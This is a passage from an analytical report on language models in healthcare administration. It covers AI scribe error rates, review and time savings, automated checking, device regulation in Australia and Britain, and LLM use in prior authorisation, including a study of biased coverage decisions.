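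The assisted notes scored higher than the manual ones on correctness (4.38 against 4.20) and completeness (4.23 against 4.03). But the raw drafts scored 4.34 for completeness, so the doctors' changes made the notes slightly less complete. The 0.11-point drop is small, and some of what the doctors cut may have been padding. The study is encouraging about assisted notes overall, but it doesn't support the idea that each edit makes a draft safer.

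### How often AI scribes make mistakes

AI scribes make review harder because the source is a conversation that has already ended. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed count of scribe errors in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They ran 18 experiments, mostly to compare ways of prompting GPT-4 to write up mock consultations, with 25 consultations in each. Two doctors compared every note with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

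| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

GPs sign whole notes, so the number of errors per note matters more than the low percentages per sentence. The 450 notes contained 370 major errors, or about 0.8 per note. At that rate, a GP who saw 25 patients a day would have about 20 major errors to find.

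Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm. This is true of a single error, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

Thirty percent of the hallucinations reversed the meaning of what the doctor or patient had said. Most of these were in the plan, the part of a note that colleagues read to find out what to do. If a GP told a patient not to restart amlodipine but the note listed restarting it, the next doctor would have no way to tell that the note was wrong.

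The averages include prompts that are too error-prone for a company to sensibly use. In one experiment, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list, which produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions in 25 notes. With the same model, the best prompt produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions. A scribe's error rate can therefore change a great deal when its maker rewrites a prompt, and the doctors who use it may not know about the change.

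The best result is probably too optimistic, because the researchers apparently refined their prompts on the same mock consultations they used for testing. The model's best notes also did better than the human-written notes in earlier research, which averaged one error and four omissions. In the researchers' own experiment, however, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

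All seven authors worked for Tortus AI, which makes a scribe and supplied the first prompts they tested from its product, so the company had an interest in low error rates. To its credit, the paper reports the experiments that went badly and publishes the prompts. Its hallucination rate is still at the bottom of the range of 1.47% to 61.6% that *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* gives for studies of medical summarising. Much of that range is presumably because some studies count by sentence and others by document. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* also cites a review of 30 summarising studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

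Tests with actors also leave out some of the difficulty of real consultations. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* tested seven scribes on recordings of actors playing out eight consultations, and *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* had people read from edited scripts of real visits. Asgari and colleagues started from transcripts, so their figures can't include words that a scribe misheard. Healthwatch found that patients worry about scribes misunderstanding people with regional accents, speech differences or English as a second language. One patient with a communication disability read the scribe's notes and did not recognise in them what they had meant to say.

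### Mistakes that patients found

Cases that Healthwatch England collected, reported in the press in August 2026, show that errors can get past review. In one, a scribe dropped the word "null" from "null demyelination" in a patient's record. The patient, who happened to work in healthcare, noticed the error and reported it. Staff eventually corrected the record and told the patient it was a typo.

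Stanciuc describes another case, in which the scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. A reviewer can easily miss this kind of error because the wrong name is correctly spelled and belongs to a real drug. A GP who had discussed the drug ten minutes earlier might read the name they expected to see.

These cases can't be used to calculate an error rate, because Healthwatch received the 44 stories through a short survey that people chose to answer, and nobody knows how many consultations they came from. People with a bad experience may have been more likely to reply, while patients who never read their notes could not report errors in them. One person said that a letter to their GP was more accurate than earlier ones. Healthwatch considers it unclear whether scribes lead to more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians writing their own notes.

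The stories show that patients sometimes find errors that a health professional has missed, but patients are an unreliable safeguard. Healthwatch also commissioned a poll, in which nearly 90% of the 2,795 people who had had an appointment in the past year were unaware of a scribe being used. Many of their doctors were probably not using one, but a patient who doesn't know about the software has less reason to check what it wrote.

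Requiring review by law doesn't guarantee that it happens. Fortune (2025) describes an NHS patient whose record contained false diagnoses from an AI tool. The tool was classed as low risk, alongside bandages and examination lights, and a clinician was supposed to review its output before it entered the record. The practice appears to have let the errors through.

### Whether checking uses up the time saved

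Hospitals buy scribes mainly to save clinicians time, but thorough checking takes time. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 doctors to use one of two scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to work as usual for two months.

Doctors using the AI scribe Nabla cut their average time writing a note by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Doctors without a scribe cut theirs by 18 seconds, so Nabla itself saved about 23 seconds per note, or under eight minutes a day for a doctor with 20 patients. DAX, another AI scribe, made no clear difference.

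Doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits, so the average saving understates the saving per use. If the whole benefit came from those visits, the scribe saved about 78 seconds each time, which is still less than a thorough check could take. The transcripts in Asgari and colleagues' study averaged about 110 sentences. At ten words a sentence and 240 words a minute, reading one would take more than four and a half minutes. Doctors don't need to read the transcript if they remember the visit well, but they might need to at the end of a clinic.

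A second randomised trial found a larger time saving, using a stepped-wedge design in which everyone eventually gets the software, but in random order. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day without loss of note quality. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* describes what appears to be the same trial, with 66 clinicians in three waves of 22.

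The third trial, by Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026), had 160 volunteers try two scribes in random order. Sucharitrak reports that burnout and time spent on notes both fell. Because the researchers randomised the choice between scribes, the trial is better suited to comparing the two scribes than to comparing either with no scribe.

A much larger, non-randomised study falls between the first two results. It compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted AI scribes with 6,772 who did not. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* reports that scribes saved 16 minutes of documentation in an eight-hour day but reduced total time in the electronic record by only 13.4 minutes. The gap may be due to chance, or a little of the work may have moved elsewhere in the record.

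These measurements come from clinicians' normal work, so they should include any time clinicians spent checking in the record. This suggests that checking has not used up all the time saved. But the trials can't show that the checking was sufficient. In the UCLA trial, doctors reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", most often omissions and wrong pronouns, and there was one mild safety event. Those reports would not include errors the doctors failed to notice.

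Saving time on notes doesn't necessarily shorten the appointment. In a simulation of primary care visits, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that documentation fell from 36.3% of the visit to 11.2% when clinicians used a scribe. Including the time spent reviewing and editing, visits were shorter on average, but the difference could have been due to chance.

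The evidence on burnout is somewhat better than the evidence on time. Both scribes in the UCLA trial improved burnout scores by roughly 7% compared with usual care, although the researchers want larger trials to confirm this. The stepped-wedge trial also found less exhaustion. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reported a bigger drop, from 51.9% of clinicians with burnout to 38.8% after 30 days, but it had no comparison group. Gong and colleagues pooled the studies available to them and rated the certainty that scribes reduce burnout as low, partly because the participants were voluntary early adopters.

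Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the large non-randomised study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* that saving a few minutes a day seems too little to account for such changes. Doctors may find it less tiring to correct a note than to compose one, or to listen without typing. Either would be a benefit. But it would be worrying if doctors felt less tired partly because they had stopped reading the notes closely, and the burnout scores can't rule that out. Sucharitrak argues that AI tends to move work from writing to checking, and potentially from doctors to nurses and assistants, whose burnout these studies rarely measure.

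### Checks that don't rely on a signature

A clinician's signature and edits don't show which errors they missed. Yesil recommends that hospitals compare the model's unedited drafts with the final records to find errors that persist. Keeping the drafts is easy, but having someone check them against the source is difficult. That check is necessary because comparing the two texts alone would show that a doctor had left "multiple sclerosis" unchanged, but not that it was wrong.

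Once a hospital knows which errors doctors miss, it may be able to prevent them without relying on more careful review. The software could leave ambiguous abbreviations as the doctor wrote them, or prompt the doctor to clarify them. Unexpanded abbreviations would be awkward in a letter to a patient, but in a letter to a GP, leaving "MS" as written is safer than expanding it to the wrong disease.

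Another approach is to link statements to their sources, as Stanford's drafting system did. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* tested a version of this for patients with heart failure. The model answered a fixed set of questions about each patient, and the summary linked key details to the original documents. In a small pilot, doctors who relied on the summaries often reviewed charts faster without losing accuracy.

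The links would do little to clarify the abbreviation, since the source would still have "MS". The fixed questions are more promising because they can expose some omissions. For example, a blank answer to a question about new allergies is easier to notice than a missing sentence. But the questions help only with things someone thought to ask about, and a list designed for pneumonia might not include a question about falls.

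Software can also do some of the checking. HLTH (2026) describes VeriFact, a Stanford system that compares each statement in a generated document with the patient's record and explains any inconsistency. It could check every document without getting tired. Because it checks only the statements in the document, it cannot detect omissions. It also uses a language model to judge those statements. If that model and the model that wrote the document both misread "MS" as multiple sclerosis, VeriFact will confirm the mistake.

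Hospitals can find out how well any of these methods work by auditing a random sample of signed documents against the full record. If 1% of signed summaries contained a serious error, an auditor who read 100 of them would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one. Reading 300 would raise the chance to 95%. That is a lot for one ward but manageable for a hospital that produces tens of thousands of summaries a year. Unlike the doctor who signs, the auditor can take as long as each summary needs.

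Automating part of the audit would allow larger samples. *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project* (Hudson, James and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to recognise good content using 1,876 summaries that clinicians had graded. A hospital could use such a model to choose which summaries an auditor reads, as long as the auditor also reads some that it rated highly, because otherwise nobody would find the errors it misses.

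## Administrative tools that influence treatment

Some software counts as administrative even though it affects what treatment patients get. An AI scribe may gain a feature that suggests diagnoses, software that drafts discharge letters may add advice that no doctor gave, and an insurer may use a language model to help decide whether to pay for an operation. How regulators treat such software depends on how they define administrative use.

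### Scribes that gain functions in Australia

The Therapeutic Goods Administration regulates medical devices in Australia. Under its guidance, a scribe is not a device if it only turns a clinical conversation into a written record and adds no clinical content that the health professional did not state. A scribe that suggests diagnoses, treatments or tests is likely to be a device.

The TGA's guidance is similar to the MHRA's nine examples, but the TGA also considers how a reasonable user would use the product, given its design and marketing. It adds the condition that software drafting discharge summaries must not determine what is relevant in the patient's record.

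Taken literally, that condition would exclude almost any useful tool, since every summary selects from the record. Under another part of the Australian guidance, though, selecting information makes a tool a device only if the purpose is to generate suggestions about diagnosis or treatment. The guidance leaves unclear whether a tool that selects facts for a summary but suggests nothing is a device. The Royal College of Physicians raised the same problem in Britain.

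The TGA also spent about a year checking what scribes on the market do. According to Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026), the TGA identified around 100 suppliers, sent them a voluntary survey and got 40 responses. It then focused on the 12 most widely used scribes. Eight had functions likely to meet the definition of a device, two needed more information, and two were unlikely to be devices.

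These proportions may not hold for the rest of the market. The most popular products may have more features than others, and a supplier that suspected it was breaking the law had little reason to answer a voluntary survey. Many of the products began as transcription software, and the TGA thinks some suppliers may never have considered device rules.

Yesil (2026) writes in *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules* that no supplier had registered its scribe as a device. Even if that is right, it doesn't prove that all eight products were illegal, because Australia exempts some decision support software from registration. Exempt software may only make recommendations to health professionals, and it must not replace their judgement or analyse data from another device. It must also show how it produced each recommendation. Some scribes would probably fail that last condition, since the TGA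 found that it was not always clear how they selected or generated information. Exempt software is still a device and must meet safety requirements, whereas similar software in the United States may not count as a device.

The TGA announced enforcement before it published these results. In August 2026 Tracey Duffy, head of its product quality division, told a conference that the review had "moved into compliance action" against suppliers whose scribes worked as devices without approval (Medical Republic, *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns*, 2026). She also said that suppliers lacked controls for monitoring their products, and that action could follow within 12 months. Harradine's TGA presentation, *Software and AI compliance and reforms*, lists enforcement options ranging from warning letters to criminal prosecution. A supplier can also comply by removing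 the feature that makes its scribe a device.

### The boundary for Tortus

A similar question arose in Britain at the MHRA's workshop in February 2026, where one case study was the scribe made by Tortus, the company whose researchers counted scribe errors in mock consultations. Tortus had declared it a Class I device that transcribes consultations, extracts clinically relevant information and arranges it into notes and letters. The delegates discussed when extra functions would turn it into decision support, which would probably move it to a higher class. They did not agree on an exact point, and noted that regulators had no established standards for benchmarking scribes.

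Five months later, the MHRA's new interpretation placed scribes with only those basic functions outside device law. A Class I product could therefore lose its device classification without any change to its software.

Delegates also raised two risks that have little to do with a scribe's class. One was that errors could become more severe as the scribe connected more deeply to patients' records. A GP who has to copy a dose from a draft by hand may notice that it is wrong. If the software enters the dose directly into the medication list, the mistake could reach the next prescription.

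The other was a "reliance bias paradox", in which clinicians stop checking a scribe's notes because it has been accurate. Suppose a scribe makes 100 errors in 1,000 notes and doctors catch 80% of them, leaving 20. An update cuts the errors to 40, but doctors now find errors so rarely that they check less carefully and catch only 40%. That leaves 24 errors, so the final notes are slightly worse than before the update.

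The delegates suggested that makers of products near the boundary between medical devices and other products publish a "disqualification statement" explaining why their product is not a device and how they stop it from gaining medical functions. The MHRA could not enforce such a statement, but a hospital could check each update against it.

### Lifestyle advice in discharge letters

The same advice can be medical for one patient and not for another. Delegates at the workshop saw a recommendation to walk 10,000 steps as lifestyle advice in most cases, but thought it could be medical advice for someone taking obesity medication.

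In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, Rust, Frings and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite 20 German cardiology discharge summaries in plain language and, in a separate step, generate lifestyle recommendations for each patient. The original summaries contained 32 lifestyle recommendations in total, and three of the summaries had none. The model produced 410, or about 20 per patient, though only 64 were distinct.

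In this small study, twelve doctors assessed the results, with three rating each set of recommendations. They agreed that the model's own advice was relevant in 92% of the 60 ratings and harmless in 88%. Its plain rewrites of what other doctors had written did no better on harmlessness, at 83% or 88% depending on the prompt, partly because some left out medication doses.

The remaining 12% is seven ratings, which must have come from three to seven of the 20 patients' sets. Some of the doctors who gave those ratings may have been neutral about the advice rather than thinking it harmful. No patient followed any of the advice, and the researchers did not check it systematically against clinical guidelines.

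The advice scored lowest on personalisation, which doctors accepted in only 70% of ratings. One doctor questioned whether the sports advice suited a patient with Parkinson's disease. Another remarked that the drug colchicine had worked in studies but was not yet in guidelines, so at least one set of "lifestyle" recommendations had apparently included drug treatment. Rust and colleagues think that removing identifying details from the summaries may explain some of the poor personalisation.

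A maker could improve the advice by tailoring it to each patient's age, illnesses and abilities, but that would make the software look more like a medical device. Delegates thought the workshop's other case study, a health coach app from Numan, would approach device status once it began to interpret a user's own medical data, such as blood tests. A maker who wants to avoid device rules therefore has a reason to keep the advice generic, even though a patient with Parkinson's needs something more specific.

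### Root causes and remedies

Models that sort incident reports only label what staff have written. In the radiotherapy study mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues prompted four models to go further and work out why incidents had happened and what to do about them. They gave each model only the incident accounts from 19 published American cases, for which a national panel of experts had already written analyses. Two medical physicists from a group of five then judged each result without knowing which model had produced it.

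| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Grok 3 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested causes that matched the panel's analysis | 70% | 70% | 61% | 66% |
| Suggested causes that the physicists judged correct | 92% | 88% | 82% | 77% |
| Analyses with false or unsupported information | 11% | 32% | 29% | 61% |
| Quality of suggested remedies (1 to 5) | 4.79 | 4.42 | 4.50 | 4.08 |

The physicists accepted many causes that the panel had not listed. The panel may have left some out, but the physicists could not inspect the equipment or interview the staff, so "correct" here mostly means plausible. Wang and colleagues describe the false information as generally minor but did not measure its severity. These public cases may also have been in the models' training data.

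One case was a routine alert that involved no patient harm or workflow failure. Three of the four models explained a failure that had not happened. The fourth produced no root-cause analysis, which the experts agreed was right, but it failed on every measure because the scoring was based on the assumption that there was a cause to find.

If a language model misidentifies the cause of a medical error, the hospital's response can affect many patients. Suppose a model attributes a patient's double dose of morphine to the lack of a second check, and the hospital starts requiring two nurses to sign for every dose. If the real cause was a confusing label, nurses may still misread it, and patients will wait longer for pain relief. A safety committee would have to approve the change first and might spot the problem. But the software would probably not be a medical device, because it gives no advice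 about a particular patient.

### Prior authorisation

For prior authorisation, doctors send records, codes and a justification to the insurer before treatment, and someone compares them with its criteria. This is administrative work, but a patient who cannot afford the treatment may go without it if the insurer refuses to pay.

*Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology* cites surveys in which US physicians reported spending 12 to 13 hours a week on about 39 prior authorisation requests. In one of these surveys, by the American Medical Association, 24% of physicians reported serious consequences such as hospitalisation, permanent impairment or death. The surveys rely on doctors' own accounts of a process they dislike, and cover prior authorisation in general rather than AI.

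Doctors can use language models to draft letters asking insurers to cover treatment, and insurers can use them to compare a patient's record with their coverage criteria. nH Predict, the best known of the older prediction tools, instead estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with earlier patients. A 2023 lawsuit alleges that the insurer UnitedHealth used it to wrongly refuse care, while the company says that the tool does not make coverage decisions. A language model can consider details in a patient's notes that such a forecast would miss, and it can give a reason in words, though that reason may not reflect what determined its answer.

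Most evidence on wrongful refusals doesn't separate the two kinds of software. *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction* (Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that AI may raise insurers' refusal rates as much as 16-fold, but a higher refusal rate doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. The inspector general of the US health department examined requests from June 2019, before insurers had today's language models, and found that 13% of those refused by private Medicare Advantage plans met Medicare's coverage rules. No published study seems to have measured the same share for a language model used by an insurer, so the evidence on these models comes from experiments.

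### Two experiments on coverage decisions

In *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, Seo, Kim and Kim (2026) wrote 222 fictional cases based on South Korea's rules for cancer drugs. A third met every rule, a third broke at least one, and a third lacked a fact needed to decide. They gave six models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI the official rules with each case.

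| Correct answer | Share that the models got right |
|---|---|
| Eligible | 93.2% to 98.6% |
| Ineligible | 86.5% to 97.3% |
| Impossible to determine | 44.6% to 70.3% |

Cases with a missing fact accounted for 196 of the models' 235 errors. In 188 of those, the model declared the patient eligible when the correct answer was that eligibility could not be determined. The models that explained a non-existent radiotherapy failure also supplied information that was not in the record, but the eligibility errors usually favoured the patient.

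Wrongful refusals could still be numerous, because most real requests may well be valid. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 requests meet the rules. At the rates in the experiment, a model would fail to approve between 126 and 612 of those 9,000. It might ask for more information on some instead of refusing them, though that also takes time. In South Korea the reviewers check claims after treatment, so a mistake there mainly costs the hospital money.

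Wu and colleagues tested whether irrelevant details affect a language model's decisions. They told GPT-4o to act as an insurer's medical reviewer with limited resources and choose how to rebuild a patient's tongue after cancer surgery. The options were a simple skin graft or a flap of tissue from the forearm, which is more expensive but can restore speech and swallowing better. They ran the prompt 19,900 times, changing only details such as age, race, income and drug use.

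GPT-4o approved the flap in 73% of runs for a 30-year-old Asian man, 60% for a white man of the same age and 30% for a Black man. The Black-white gap reversed when the prompt gave race and high socioeconomic status but not sex, with approval at 57% for a Black patient and 24% for a white one. Approval seems to have varied erratically with details that should not have mattered, rather than always favouring the same group.

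Most of these differences disappeared once the researchers described the expected wound and stated that the flap would work better. Approval rose to at least 98% for every combination of age, sex, race and socioeconomic status, but was still only 77% for heavy drinkers and 60% for users of illegal drugs. The improvement is weak reassurance because the new prompt practically contained the answer. A human reviewer would also have had trouble spotting the problem in the original runs that varied age, sex and race, because the model's stated reasons didn't mention race or sex.

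### American rules on refusals

Device regulators have little to do with prior authorisation. Harradine lists reimbursement among the things Australia's TGA does not regulate, and in the United States prior authorisation software would probably fall under the exclusion for administrative support. American insurance law does regulate the authorisation decision.

Medicare Advantage plans may use algorithms, but they must consider each patient's circumstances. A physician or another suitable health professional must review any refusal on medical grounds before the plan issues it. Since January 2026, federal rules have also required these plans and many Medicaid insurers to give a specific reason for a refusal and to decide non-drug requests within 72 hours if they are urgent and within seven days otherwise.

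Some states have gone further. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from using AI to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and only a physician or another qualified professional can make those decisions. In Arizona, a law in force since July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each refusal on those grounds individually. State laws like these generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage or to employers that pay their staff's medical claims themselves.

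California's law in effect lets software approve requests but allows only a person to refuse them. In Seo and colleagues' experiment, the models' main weakness was approving too readily, which the law doesn't prevent. Leaving approvals to software is sensible if the aim is to protect patients, because a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. But the protection depends on the reviewer reading the case properly, and the reviewer works for the insurer that would have to pay.

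### Three ways to draw the line

Regulators could define administrative software by what its maker claims, by what it does, or by what happens when it is wrong. The three approaches sort these products differently:

| Product | Maker's claims | Function | Consequence of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe sold for note-taking that also suggests diagnoses | Administrative | Medical | Serious |
| Tool that drafts discharge summaries | Administrative | Administrative, unless selecting facts counts as judgement | Serious if it omits an allergy |
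| Plain-language rewrite with lifestyle advice | Administrative | Medical if the advice is personal | Usually minor, serious for some patients |
| Root-cause analysis of incidents | Administrative | Advisory, but not about one patient | Could affect many patients, after a committee's approval |
| Prior authorisation | Administrative | Applies medical criteria to one patient | Serious for a refusal, minor for an approval |

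The first column assumes that each maker avoids medical claims. But neither the MHRA nor the TGA relies on claims alone. Both disregard a disclaimer if the product has a medical feature. Delegates at the MHRA's workshop wanted to go further and base a product's status on its actual functions and risks.

Classifying a tool by its maker's claims is easy, because a regulator can read the maker's website and instructions. The maker also knows before launch which rules will apply. However, makers can influence the classification by rewording their adverts.

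Judging a tool by its function catches a scribe that suggests diagnoses, whatever its maker calls it. But someone has to test each product and retest it after updates. The TGA spent about a year reviewing 12 scribes and still lacked information on two of them. If the 27 scribes in use across the NHS in England were each updated monthly, they would need 324 checks a year. A function test also misses omissions, because software that leaves out Mrs Harker's allergy adds nothing new.

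Only the consequence test covers both the missing allergy and the wrongful refusal. It also takes the most work to apply properly, because someone has to follow errors through to patients, which hardly any studies of administrative tools have done. The test also needs a limit. A booking system that loses a letter can delay cancer treatment, so a strict version of the test would cover nearly all hospital software.

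Before buying a product, a hospital could work out who will act on its output, how soon, and whether anyone is likely to notice a mistake first. Mrs Harker's GP will act on her discharge summary within days, and if it omits an allergy, probably no one will notice before then.
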